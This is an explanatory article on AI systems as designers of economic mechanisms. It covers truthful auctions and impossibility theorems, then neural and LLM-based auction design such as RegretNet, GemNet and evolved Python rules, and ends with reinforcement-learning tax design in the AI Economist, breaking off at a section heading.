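# AI systems as designers of rules for human participants

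## Setting the rules of a game instead of playing it

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies which rules lead self-interested people to an outcome that someone wants. It covers auctions, tax schedules, voting systems and the clearing houses that match organ donors with patients. Economists have worked on such rules by hand, using mathematical proofs, since the 1960s. According to *Automated Mechanism Design*, a survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm coined the term "automated mechanism design" in 2003 for having a computer find the rules instead. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning for Optimal Economic Design*, proposed treating the search for an auction as a training problem for a neural network. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, writes that since 2023 learning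 AI systems have both participated in mechanisms and designed them.

The best-known game-playing AI systems, such as chess programs, take the rules as given and choose moves. A designer chooses the rules that other people play by. Suppose four people can each pay into a common pot, which grows before someone divides it. The players decide how much to pay in, and the designer, who pays in nothing, decides the formula for dividing the pot. If the formula is bad, the designer finds out from how the four people respond, which is usually by keeping their money. An AI designer is a trained or prompted system that chooses rules to maximise an objective, such as revenue or total income. A language model that drafts a regulation on request also produces rules, but nobody has given it a quantity to maximise, so the theory of optimal rules applies to it only loosely.

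A game consists of the participants, the moves open to each, and what every combination of moves is worth to each of them. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy. Participants usually have private information, such as what a painting is worth to a bidder, which the auctioneer does not know. A mechanism is the part of the game that a designer can write, the rules that turn what participants do or report into outcomes and payments. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz's Nobel lecture (2007), illustrates the distinction between game and mechanism with an election. The mechanism determines who takes office given the ballots. Voters' feelings about the winner are part of the game but not of the mechanism, and a legislature cannot change them directly.

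A designer who cares about everybody also needs a social welfare function, a formula that combines individuals' outcomes into one score. One such formula adds up everyone's gains, and another considers only the worst-off person. These two formulas can rank the same pair of mechanisms in opposite orders.

### One item, two auctions

A seller offers one item to two bidders, who submit sealed bids, and the higher bid wins. Ada values the item at 10 and Ben at 7.

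Suppose first that the winner pays her own bid. Ada has no reason to bid 10, since winning at that price leaves her with nothing. She should bid lower, and how much lower depends on what she believes about Ben. Suppose each believes that the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12, and that the other bids half of it. A bid of *b* (up to 6) then wins with probability *b*/6, so a bidder with value *v* has an expected gain of (*v* − *b*) × *b*/6, which is largest at *b* = *v*/2. Bidding half is therefore each bidder's best response when the other does the same, which makes it an equilibrium. Ada bids 5, Ben bids 3.5 and the seller collects 5. With *n* bidders, the same reasoning gives a bid of (*n* − 1)/*n* times the value, the general formula in Garrido-Merchán (2026), *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* This result depends on the bidders' beliefs about each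 other being accurate. If Ada wrongly expected Ben to bid very low and offered 3, Ben would win the item even though she values it more.

If one rule changes so that the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. To see why, let *p* be the highest bid among her rivals. Her own bid determines whether she wins, but it doesn't affect *p*, the price she pays if she does.

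- If her value *v* is above *p*, bidding *v* wins and gains her *v* − *p*. Every other winning bid gains exactly the same, and a losing bid gains nothing.
- If *v* is below *p*, bidding *v* loses and costs nothing. A bid high enough to win would cost her *p* − *v*.
- If *v* equals *p*, winning and losing are worth the same to her.

A bidder can never do better than bidding her own value for the item, *v*, whatever her rivals do and whatever she believes about them. If Ada bids 10 and Ben bids 7, Ada wins and pays 7. If Ben had bid 11 instead, he would have won but paid 10 for something worth 7 to him.

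The seller takes 7 here instead of 5, but that is an accident of these two values. Averaged over all values between 0 and 12, each auction brings in 4. The real change is in the burden on the bidders, who no longer need a theory of one another. (A seller who wants more on average can refuse bids below a minimum price, which is where the theory of optimal auctions begins.)

Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible when each participant does best by reporting the truth. The second-price auction has the strong form of this property, since bidding truthfully is best whatever the other bidders do. A weaker form, called Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that truthful reporting be best on average when everyone else is truthful.

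If participants are rational, a designer can consider only truthful mechanisms without losing any achievable outcome. This follows from the revelation principle, which holds that any outcome people reach in equilibrium under some mechanism can also be reached under a truthful one. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, proves it by imagining a trustworthy mediator. Participants tell the mediator their private information in confidence, and the mediator does for them what each would have done in the original equilibrium, including any bluffing. If someone could gain by lying to the mediator, they could also have gained by acting differently in the original game, so their original behaviour would not have been part of an equilibrium. In the pay-your-own-bid auction, the mediator would ask Ada and Ben for their values and submit bids of half those amounts.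 They can report their values truthfully because the mediator lowers the bids for them.

### The designer as first mover

Game theorists call a party that commits to a move before others respond a Stackelberg leader. A mechanism designer is a leader whose move is the game itself. Write *R* for the set of rules the designer may choose from, *E*(*r*) for the equilibria that participants can reach under the rules *r*, and *W* for the objective. The designer's problem is then:

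maximise *W*(*r*, *a*) over *r* in *R*, subject to *a* ∈ *E*(*r*)

Most of the difficulty comes from the constraint. The participants, not the designer, choose the behaviour *a*. Each responds as well as possible to the rules and to the other participants, and they all adjust again whenever *r* changes.

A player can gain by moving first. In a small game that Garrido-Merchán works through, the leader earns 2 if both players choose at once. The leader can raise this to an average of 3.5 by publicly committing to a fair coin toss between its two moves. But the follower is then indifferent between two replies, and the one that is worse for the leader would leave it with 1.5. The designer faces the same ambiguity whenever *E*(*r*) contains more than one equilibrium. Novikov describes two ways to resolve it, which score a mechanism by either the best or the worst equilibrium for the designer.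 Using the best means assuming that participants will break ties in the designer's favor. A cautious designer uses the worst, and may well choose different rules as a result.

With the revelation principle in hand, the awkward constraint turns into a set of inequalities. In the version that Curry and colleagues give, the designer chooses an outcome rule and a payment rule to maximise the expected objective, subject to two conditions on every participant, every true value *v* and every possible lie *b*:

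gain from reporting *v* ≥ gain from reporting *b*

gain from reporting *v* ≥ 0

The rules must be incentive compatible, and nobody should lose by taking part. Computers handle the problem of finding such rules well when the list of possible values is short, but much less well when it is long.

### Two limits that no designer escapes

Some combinations of goals are impossible for any mechanism to achieve, however capable its designer. The best-known example in voting is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite proved two years later. It covers voting rules that pick a single winner without using chance or payments, where at least three alternatives can win and voters may rank them in any order. Every such rule either makes one voter a dictator or can reward someone for misreporting their preferences. For example,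 in a plurality vote where ties go to A, three voters might favour A, three favour B, and one favour C with B as second choice. A wins if everyone votes honestly, so the last voter can get a better result by voting for B, which then wins.

Relaxing any one of these conditions allows a rule that gives people no reason to lie. With two alternatives, majority voting is such a rule. Drawing one ballot at random and letting it decide is another, though few electorates would accept the lottery. Payments also help, as in the second-price auction. If the alternatives lie along a line and every voter likes them less the further they are from a personal favourite, choosing the median favourite also removes any reason to lie.

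The other theorem concerns the smallest possible market, one seller and one buyer. In Myerson's example, the item is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer, all equally likely. A mediator proposes to split the difference whenever the buyer's value is higher. A seller whose true value is 0 can expect 30 if he admits it, because the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. If he claims 80, he sells only to a buyer who values the item at 100, but the price is 90, so he can expect 45 and does better by lying. The best fix that treats both sides alike removes the incentive to lie by sometimes blocking a sale, and one time in twelve it blocks a deal that both sides would have welcomed.

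Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that the problem is general. They assumed that the two traders' values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. They also assumed that either trader may decline to take part and that no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no mechanism has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The result requires that every value in each interval be possible. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 works perfectly, but no mechanism does if the values in between are also possible, however unlikely they are.

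When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the best mechanism allows trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. Full efficiency would need an outside subsidy of 1/6, equal to the average gains from trade. A simple rule also reaches 84 per cent. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. An AI system could not find a mechanism with a better equilibrium for this problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several results showing that the lost gains shrink to nothing as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

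Both theorems also help check an AI designer's work. If a system reports a rule that beats one of these bounds, it has either dropped one of the theorem's conditions or modeled the participants incorrectly.

### What a person must supply first

Before an optimiser can start, someone has to define the problem, beginning with the set of allowed rules. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), a language model proposes hospital policies as short programs that can use only a restricted vocabulary of administrative levers. A simulator then scores each program on how hospitals respond, under constraints on safety and access to care. No policy can include a lever that is missing from the vocabulary, even if that lever would have worked well.

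The objective has to come from outside too. The Nobel Prize's page on *Mechanism design theory* mentions social welfare, profit, a fair allocation and a sound environment as possible aims, and the theory is indifferent among them. The choice has consequences all the same. In the two-trader market with values between 0 and 1, a designer that maximises the traders' total gains lets them trade when their values differ by 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite also solve the problem for a broker who maximises his own profit, and he blocks every trade with a gap below 1/2, which cuts the total gains to half of what is possible. Neither designer has made a mistake. (One AI designer took the votes of the people playing under its rules as its objective.)

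The designer next needs a model of the participants. The textbook model is a probability distribution over their private values plus the assumption that everyone responds optimally. People often do not respond optimally. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that even when telling the truth is a participant's best strategy, people may fail to see this or may distrust the mechanism. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, add that people rely on rules of thumb, so a designer may need a model fitted to recorded human behaviour.

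Any such model can be wrong, so someone must also test the rules with real people. A trial on simulated participants checks the rules only against the assumptions that produced them. Tacchetti and colleagues describe most of this research as proof of concept and report that practitioners do not consider their own mechanisms ready for deployment.

Last, somebody needs the authority to put the rules into force. Hurwicz insisted that implementation requires money, information and authorising legislation. He also rejected the common claim that an equilibrium enforces itself. By definition, nobody in equilibrium gains by switching to another legal strategy, but somebody may gain a lot by switching to an illegal one. For example, the winner of a second-price auction can refuse to pay. Making legal strategies more attractive than illegal ones requires people who can check claims and collect debts,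 and Hurwicz's lecture is largely about who oversees those people.

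## Computing auction rules that keep bidders truthful

Auctions are the easiest setting in which to have a machine design the rules, because theory provides a model of how participants behave. If the rules are incentive compatible, the designer can assume that bidders report their true values and only has to search for the best such rules. Most researchers in this area require the strong form of incentive compatibility, and they call rules that have it strategy-proof or truthful.

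### A table with a row for every set of bids

*Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm 2014, first presented in 2002) proposed having a computer build a new mechanism for each problem. The usual first step is to replace the continuous range of possible values with a short list. An auction then becomes a table with one row for every combination of reported values. The computer must fill in each row with the probability that each bidder gets the item and the amount each one pays.

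Take a single buyer who values an item at either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Let *x*₁ and *x*₃ be the chances of getting the item after reporting 1 or 3, and *p*₁ and *p*₃ the payments. The seller's problem is:

maximise ½*p*₁ + ½*p*₃, subject to

*x*₁ − *p*₁ ≥ 0 (the low-value buyer does not lose by taking part)

3*x*₃ − *p*₃ ≥ 3*x*₁ − *p*₁ (the high-value buyer does not gain by reporting 1)

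Two mirror-image conditions also apply, but they don't affect the result here. The seller can charge the low-value buyer at most *x*₁. If the high-value buyer always gets the item, the second condition caps *p*₃ at 3 − 2*x*₁. Average revenue is then (3 − *x*₁)/2, which is largest when *x*₁ is zero. The best rule is therefore a fixed price of 3, which earns 1.5 on average even though half the buyers don't buy. A price of 1 would always sell the item but earn only 1.

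The objective and constraints in this problem are all sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. Allowing the entries to be probabilities makes the problem easier. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, in settings without payments, finding the best rule is NP-complete if the rule may not use chance, and no known algorithm solves such problems in time bounded by a fixed power of their size. If the rule may use chance, the problem becomes tractable, and the best rule is at least as good as the best one without chance.

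The table's size is the obstacle. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) points out that it has *k*^(*nm*) rows for *n* bidders, *m* items and *k* possible values per item. Two bidders, three items and five values give 15,625 rows. Each row has six probabilities and two payments, for a total of 125,000 unknowns. In every row, each bidder could pretend to have any of 124 other sets of values, which adds almost 4 million conditions.

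Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) ran this program in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, and it took 69 hours. The resulting rule was also poor, because real values fall between the five on the list. After rounding, the rule left some bidders worse off than if they had stayed away and gave others a reason to lie. A finer version did not finish within a week of computing.

### What the seller's best auction costs the bidders

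For a single item no table is necessary, because Roger Myerson found the revenue-maximising auction by hand in 1981. His solution replaces each bidder's value *v* with a "virtual value":

*r*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*)

Here *F*(*v*) is the probability that the bidder's value is at most *v*, and *f*(*v*) is the density of values at *v*. The subtracted term is the revenue the seller loses by being willing to sell at *v*, since bidders with higher values could then pay less. Myerson proved that a truthful auction's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. When values are independent and *r* rises with *v*, the seller therefore maximizes expected revenue by giving the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keeping it if every virtual value is negative.

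Suppose two bidders have values that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then *r*(*v*) = 2*v* − 1, which is negative below 1/2. The best auction for the seller is the second-price auction with a reserve price, or minimum bid, of 1/2. Without the reserve, the winner pays the lower of the two values, which is 1/3 on average. With it, there are three cases:

- Both values exceed 1/2 (probability 1/4). The winner pays the lower one, 2/3 on average, which contributes 1/6 to expected revenue.
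- Exactly one exceeds 1/2 (probability 1/2). The winner pays the reserve, which contributes 1/4.
- Neither does (probability 1/4). The item goes unsold.

The reserve raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, but the bidders together lose twice as much as the seller gains. Without a reserve, the item goes to whoever values it more, which creates 2/3 of value on average, split equally between the seller and the bidders. With the reserve, the total falls to 7/12 and the bidders' combined gain falls from 1/3 to 1/6.

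Both auctions are truthful, so the choice between them depends on the objective. A designer told to maximise total gains would leave the reserve out, and one told to maximise revenue would put it in. (The seller must also know how values are distributed, and one who estimates this from past bids gives regular bidders a reason to bid low.)

Myerson also showed that two conditions make a single-item auction truthful. The allocation must be monotone, meaning that a winner who raises her bid still wins, and the winner must pay the lowest bid that would have won. A program that searches for truthful single-item auctions therefore only has to find a monotone allocation, because the allocation determines the payments. No comparably simple method is known for auctions of several items, and even the case of two bidders and two items has not been completely solved.

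### RegretNet: training networks against the best lie

Dütting and colleagues replaced the table with two neural networks in a system called RegretNet. Both networks take all the bids as input. For each item, the allocation network outputs each bidder's chance of getting it and the chance that it stays unsold. These chances add up to 1, so the network cannot give an item away twice. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of her expected value from the allocation, as calculated from her bids. A truthful bidder therefore never expects to lose by taking part.

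Truthfulness is harder to build in, so RegretNet measures how far an auction falls short of it. A bidder's regret is the most she could have gained by lying while everyone else told the truth:

regret = expected value of [gain from the best false bid − gain from the true bid]

In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, if Ada values the item at 10 and Ben values it at 7, Ada gains nothing by bidding 10 and almost 3 by bidding just above 7, so her regret is 3. In a second-price auction, her regret is zero. An auction is truthful exactly when every bidder's expected regret is zero.

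Training then minimises a single number:

−revenue + Σ *λ*ᵢ × regretᵢ + (*ρ*/2) × (Σ regretᵢ)²

The weights *λ* and *ρ* set the price of leaving bidders a reason to lie. The procedure is:

1. Draw 128 random sets of bidders' values.
2. For every bidder in every set, start from some false bid and improve it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that raises the bidder's gain.
3. Compute the revenue from truthful bids and the regret from these lies, then adjust both networks to lower the number above.
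4. Every 100 rounds, raise each *λ* in proportion to the regret that remains.

In practice, the networks find revenue first and shed regret later.

Dütting and colleagues first tested RegretNet on five problems with one buyer and two items, for which economists already knew the best auction. RegretNet came close each time, and its maps of which items the buyer gets resembled the known solutions. When the buyer's value for each item is uniform between 0 and 1, selling the items separately at 1/2 each earns 0.5 on average, and the best truthful auction earns 0.550. RegretNet earned 0.554, more than any truthful auction can, and Dütting and colleagues attributed the excess to the small regret that remained.

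With two bidders and two items, a case where nobody knew the best auction, RegretNet earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best result from searching within known families of truthful auctions. RegretNet also handled five bidders and ten items in under 13 hours, a problem far too large for the linear program.

### Why low measured regret is weaker than proof

An auction is not truthful if even one bidder can profit by lying, so a search that finds no profitable lie proves very little. RegretNet's regret is an average over sampled values, so it can be low even when a few bidders could gain a lot by lying. It also depends on how hard the program searched. The revenue figures are calculated as if everyone bids truthfully, but bidders with money at stake may search harder for profitable lies than the program did.

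You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested how much this matters for RegretNet and three systems modelled on it. With three bidders and ten items, one of the three, RegretFormer, had a measured regret of 0.005 under its own test settings and 0.144, or 28 times as much, under the search settings of another system, ALGnet. ALGnet's own measured regret grew 33-fold when the search ran for 2,000 steps instead of 100. With five bidders, it was 0.00015 after a three-hour search and 0.00524 after a 217-hour search.

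They also offer a test for underestimated regret that takes little computation. It considers only lies about one item at a time, and the best of these can never gain a bidder more than the best lie overall. If a reported regret is below what this test finds, the original search must have missed a more profitable lie. A reported regret can pass the test and still be too low, since a bidder who wants several items may gain most by lying about all of them at once.

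### Menus and other exact guarantees

*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) builds truthfulness into the auction's structure. Each bidder faces a menu of bundles and prices that depends only on the other bidders' bids, and automatically receives the option that is best for her according to her own bid. A false bid cannot change her menu, so it cannot get her a better option than a truthful bid would. The second-price auction already works this way. If Ada bids 10 and Ben bids 7, Ada's menu is "nothing for 0" or "the item for 7", and Ben's is "nothing for 0" or "the item for 10".

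With several items for sale, two bidders may choose bundles that contain the same item. Scaling back their shares would restore the incentive to lie, because a bidder's own report affects what her rivals choose and so how much of her bundle she loses. GemNet penalises such clashes during training and removes the remaining ones afterwards by changing prices. It goes through a grid of possible bids and adjusts each menu until the bidder prefers some available bundle to every unavailable one. This is always possible because, in the worst case, every other option can be made so expensive that she prefers to receive nothing and pay nothing.

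Extending the proof to every possible bid requires a further argument for bids between the grid points. The design of Wang and colleagues' networks limits how fast a menu can change as bids change. From this limit they calculate a safety margin *s* such that no option's appeal can shift by more than *s*/2 between a grid point and any bid in its neighbourhood. An option that leads by at least *s* at the grid point therefore stays best throughout the neighbourhood. A second margin leaves enough of each item unallocated to absorb small changes in the bundles.

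Average revenue in two of their tests, with all values uniform between 0 and 1, was as follows:

| Auction | Exactly truthful | 2 bidders, 2 items | 3 bidders, 3 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate second-price auctions | yes | 0.667 | 1.499 |
| The same with Myerson's reserve | yes | 0.833 | 1.592 |
| AMenuNet (searches a known truthful family) | yes | 0.863 | 1.632 |
| GemNet | yes | 0.878 | 1.675 |
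| RegretNet or RegretFormer, whichever was better | no | 0.908 | 1.681 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, GemNet's figure for the smaller test is 0.8979.)

Jiang and colleagues helped settle whether RegretNet's lead was real. They train a network to compute a ceiling on the revenue of any truthful auction. For uniform values, the network's structure makes every output a valid ceiling, so poor training can only make it looser. The ceiling is within 1.8 per cent of GemNet's revenue for two bidders and two items, and within 3.7 per cent for three bidders and two items. RegretNet's reported revenue can exceed the ceiling, which means that part of it comes from failing to keep bidders truthful. For other distributions, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the bound becomes valid in the limit, as the grid gets finer.

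Other researchers have extended menus to new settings. *BundleFlow* (2025) handles a single bidder for whom a bundle may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, but GemNet's price adjustment still requires too much computation to extend this to several bidders. *MenuNet* (2026) applies menus to matching markets where institutions have flexible quotas.

In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) return to single-item auctions, but with bidders whose values are correlated, so a high bid from one is evidence about the others' values. Applying Myerson's formula directly tends to produce an allocation that is not monotone. They train a very small neural network to imitate this allocation, and the network is too crude to reproduce most of the violations of monotonicity.

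A second program then searches every possible bid for a case in which raising a winning bid makes it lose. If it finds none, the auction is truthful. Otherwise, the researchers train the network further on the counterexamples. As a last resort, they raise the winner's price high enough that she would win with any higher bid.

They compared revenue with an upper bound that may be higher than any truthful auction can reach. With two bidders, their auctions fell short of the bound by 0.26 per cent on average, and a version of RegretNet repaired by the same methods fell short by 2.7 per cent. With five bidders, the repaired RegretNet fell short by 2.8 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for an ordinary second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. Some of RegretNet's apparent advantage over simple auctions therefore disappears once it is repaired so that bidders have no reason to lie.

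### Rules written as code

A neural network can compute a truthful auction rule that nobody can read. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) had a language model write the rule as a short Python function instead. The function takes the bids and returns a score for each bidder and one for the seller keeping the item. The option with the highest score wins, and hand-written code handles the rest of the auction.

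The most important part of that code is the fixing process, which makes any allocation monotone. Suppose that, with Ben's bid held constant, the function gives Ada the item if she bids between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.8. This is not monotone, since a bid of 0.55 wins and a bid of 0.7 loses. The fixing code starts from a bid of 1 and moves down until Ada stops winning, at 0.8, and makes this her price. If she bid only 0.55, the item stays unsold. (The code moves in steps of 0.00001, so it could miss a narrower gap.)

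The program then scores the repaired rule in simulation by its average revenue over 10,000 random sets of bids. It stores the function with its score and prompts the model with some earlier functions to write a new one. This cycle repeats hundreds of times. Functions that need heavy repair sell less often and score badly, so the search tends to drop them. In a second version, the score measures how closely the function imitates a previously trained RegretNet.

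As a first test, Liu and colleagues gave the system Myerson's problem. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the system started from a function that returned zero and reached the virtual-value formula after about 200 rounds. Stronger models wrote the formula in one or two rounds and cited Myerson, so they were reproducing an answer from their training data, which would be little help with an unsolved problem. When the researchers deleted the prompt's opening sentence, which told the model it was a mechanism design expert, GPT-4o no longer connected the problem to Myerson's work and also had to search for the formula.

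A harder test had no known best answer. Four bidders compete for two identical items, and each winner pays the third-highest bid, so payments total 0.8 on average. There is no seller, so the aim is to return as much of this money as possible to the bidders without ever paying out more than came in. To keep bidders truthful, a bidder's refund cannot depend on her own bid. The best earlier hand-made rule returned 0.494 on average, and the evolved code returned 0.584. Code that imitated a neural network returned 0.592, and the network itself returned 0.625. In an auction with two related bidders, the evolved code only tied with Myerson's auction at 0.3857, while RegretNet reached 0.3878.

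Readable code is easier to test and reason about, and people can check it for unfairness before anyone uses it. For example, one evolved function plainly amounts to a reserve price of 0.5. But the function is only part of the mechanism, so anyone checking such an auction also has to read the fixing code. Liu and colleagues report that this function earned more than an ordinary reserve-price rule in their system because the fixing process gave the two rules different payments.

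A misleading score can also favor the wrong rule even when the rules are readable. In some runs on Myerson's problem, the search found the right formula and then replaced it with a worse one that happened to score slightly better on the 3,000 sampled bids. Liu and colleagues could spot the mistake because they knew the correct answer. Scoring each function on three distributions at once did not solve the problem.

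### Proofs that a machine can check

By 2026, language models were also helping to invent mechanisms and prove theorems about them. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) is about dividing goods among people. A person's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself by sorting the goods into one bundle per person and receiving the worst bundle. OpenAI models drafted a mechanism that gives everyone at least 1/7 of this share, along with a proof. The human authors reworked the argument and raised the fraction to 2/13, then gave their new ideas to GPT-6 Pro, which reached 1/6. The human authors checked every step by hand.

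Other work uses software for some of the checking. Guo and colleagues' verification program covers every possible bid, but it certifies one trained auction at a time rather than proving a general theorem. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (2026) concerns truthful rules for choosing where to put a facility on a network when people report their own locations. Working with the authors, Claude developed a program that verifies lower bounds, which limit how well any such rule can perform.

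*EconCSLib* (2026) is a library of results from economics and computation, translated with AI help into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Its author expects it to help verify both AI-generated and human proofs. Formalizing one paper took 52,018 lines and revealed an apparent factor-of-two error in a printed bound. The corrected bound, which Lean verified, is enough for the result that depends on it. Lean can confirm only the formal statement, so a person still has to check that it matches the original English. The library lists none of this paper's 42 items as reviewed.

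## Learning tax rules against simulated workers who adapt

No income tax lets its designer know in advance how people will behave, as a truthful auction does. Taxes change how much people work, what they trade and when they earn, and no theorem predicts how interacting workers will respond to an untried tax schedule. The designer therefore needs either an estimate of how people respond or simulated participants who learn how to respond.

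### A formula that rests on one estimate

In 2001 the economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula for the best income tax in a simple economy. Each person decides once how much to work, nobody's choice affects anyone else's pay, and the state hands the revenue back in equal shares. The best marginal rate at income *z*, meaning the tax on the next coin earned, is:

*T*′ = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

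- *G* is the value the designer places on an extra coin for people earning more than *z*, relative to the average person. If *G* is 0.2, a coin in their hands counts for a fifth of a coin in average hands.
- *a* compares the number of people earning about *z* with the number earning more. It equals *z* × *f*(*z*) / (1 − *F*(*z*)), where *F*(*z*) is the share of people earning at most *z* and *f*(*z*) is the density of incomes there.
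- *e* is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of the next coin, 1 − *T*′, rises by 1 per cent.

Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the formula in *LLM Economist* by considering a slight rise in the rate on a narrow band of incomes around *z*. Everyone above the band pays a little more, and each coin that moves from them to the population as a whole is worth a net 1 − *G*. People inside the band keep less of what they earn there, so they earn less and the state loses revenue. This loss is *ae* × *T*′/(1 − *T*′) for each coin gained from the people above. At the best rate the gain and the loss are equal, which gives the formula.

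Suppose *G* is 0.2 and *a* is 2. If *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 0.8/1.3, or about 62 per cent. If *e* is 0.5, it is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent. Only the estimate of how strongly people respond has changed; the incomes and the designer's values are the same in both cases. Tacchetti and colleagues note that optimal rates can range from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the elasticity assumed.

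Past data can also mislead because people change their behaviour when policy changes, as the economist Robert Lucas pointed out in 1976. A relationship measured under the old rules may not hold under new ones. The derivation assumes that a higher rate on one band changes only the incomes in that band, which is false if high earners buy things from low earners.

### Two levels of learning

Two-level training replaces the estimate with simulated participants who learn by reinforcement learning (RL), using trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The participants adapt to the current rules in an inner loop, while the designer adjusts the rules in an outer loop to raise its own objective, given how the participants now behave. The inner loop replaces the constraint that participants must be in equilibrium, but only approximately, because nobody can compute the equilibria of a complicated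 economy to check.

The best-known example is the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce built with David Parkes of Harvard. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small grid world where four simulated workers collect wood and stone. One unit of each makes a house, which earns its builder between 11.3 and 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Workers can also buy and sell materials on an open market. Every action takes effort. A worker's reward is the value of its coins minus that effort, and each extra coin is worth less than the one before.

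Without taxes, the workers learned to specialise, although nobody had programmed their roles. The two least skilled stopped building and sold materials, and the most skilled bought materials and built. This specialisation made the economy productive and incomes very unequal.

Each run of the simulation has ten tax periods. At the start of each period, the designer picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, whose boundaries follow the 2018 US federal brackets, with 1 coin representing $1,000. All workers face the same schedule and share the revenue equally. The designer can see workers' incomes, possessions and market prices, but not their skill or effort.

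Its objective in the main experiments is equality times productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it reaches zero when one worker owns everything. Neither measure includes the workers' effort. For example, if four workers end up with 100, 200, 300 and 400 coins, equality is 0.67 and the score is 667. If a tax leaves them with 180, 210, 240 and 270, the total falls by a tenth but equality rises to 0.89, so the score rises to 800.

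### Why joint training is unstable

As the designer and the workers learn, each changes the problem the other has to solve. When the designer raises a tax rate, habits that worked well under the old schedule stop working, and once the workers adjust, the rates that scored well before no longer do. If both learn at a similar speed, the designer is always fitting its rules to behaviour that the workers have already abandoned.

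Training is most likely to go wrong in its early stages. An untrained designer sets rates more or less at random, and an untrained worker spends a lot of effort for little income. When taxes are also high, the worker can learn that doing nothing is best and stop exploring, which leaves the designer to learn about taxation from idle workers.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a rewritten version of *The AI Economist*, steady the process by staging it:

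1. The workers first train without taxes, while the cost of effort rises gradually to its full level.
2. Taxes then begin, with a ceiling on every rate that rises from 10 to 100 per cent.
3. In this period a bonus for randomness keeps the designer's rates varied, so the workers learn how to respond to many different schedules.
4. The bonus shrinks and the designer begins to optimise, while the workers go on learning.

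The order of the training stages matters because the designer fails to improve if its randomness fades too soon, according to the published version of *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). Even with the staging, the designer's score swings up and down early in training before settling.

The workers and the designer update at the same time, so the two loops here are not nested, despite the name. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, in which a fresh set of simulated players adapts quickly to each policy and the policy changes slowly, over many such sets. This is closer to the definition of the designer's problem, but each step of the outer loop requires a full round of learning in the inner loop.

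### Results in simulation

Saez's formula is correct for a one-step economy without trade, so such an economy can be used to test the training method. With 100 workers, the trained designer arrived at nearly the same tax rates and the same welfare as the formula.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in the gather-and-build world, the AI designer scored 16 per cent higher on equality times productivity than Saez's formula, the next best option. Compared with no taxes, the AI designer's taxes raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent, which implies that the product of the two rose by about 31 per cent.

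The published version reports smaller gains over Saez:

| Objective | 4 workers | 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
| Sum of utilities, weighted towards low incomes | 8% | 2% |

Part of the drop probably comes from comparison with a better-tuned Saez formula. In 2020 the researchers estimated *e* by regression on recent incomes and tax rates. For the later version they tried many values of *e* and kept the one that gave the highest welfare. In the four-worker world, regression gave about 0.87, but the formula worked best with about 3. With *G* at 0.2 and *a* at 2, that difference would cut the formula's best rate from 31 to 12 per cent.

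Zheng and colleagues trace much of the mismatch to trade. When the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins goes up, the most skilled worker buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and so do the incomes of the two least skilled workers, although neither earns enough to pay that rate. Saez's derivation leaves out this kind of knock-on effect. The AI designer can take the effect into account without a theory of it, because the effect changes the designer's score.

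Comparing the two on equality times productivity still gives the AI designer an advantage, because it was trained on that score. Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities and improves equality times productivity only indirectly. The weighted sum is therefore the fairer measure, and on it the AI designer's lead with ten workers is 2 per cent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that any such ranking depends on the social welfare function and on people responding only through the actions in the model. Simulated workers cannot hide income, for example.

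### Moving income between tax years

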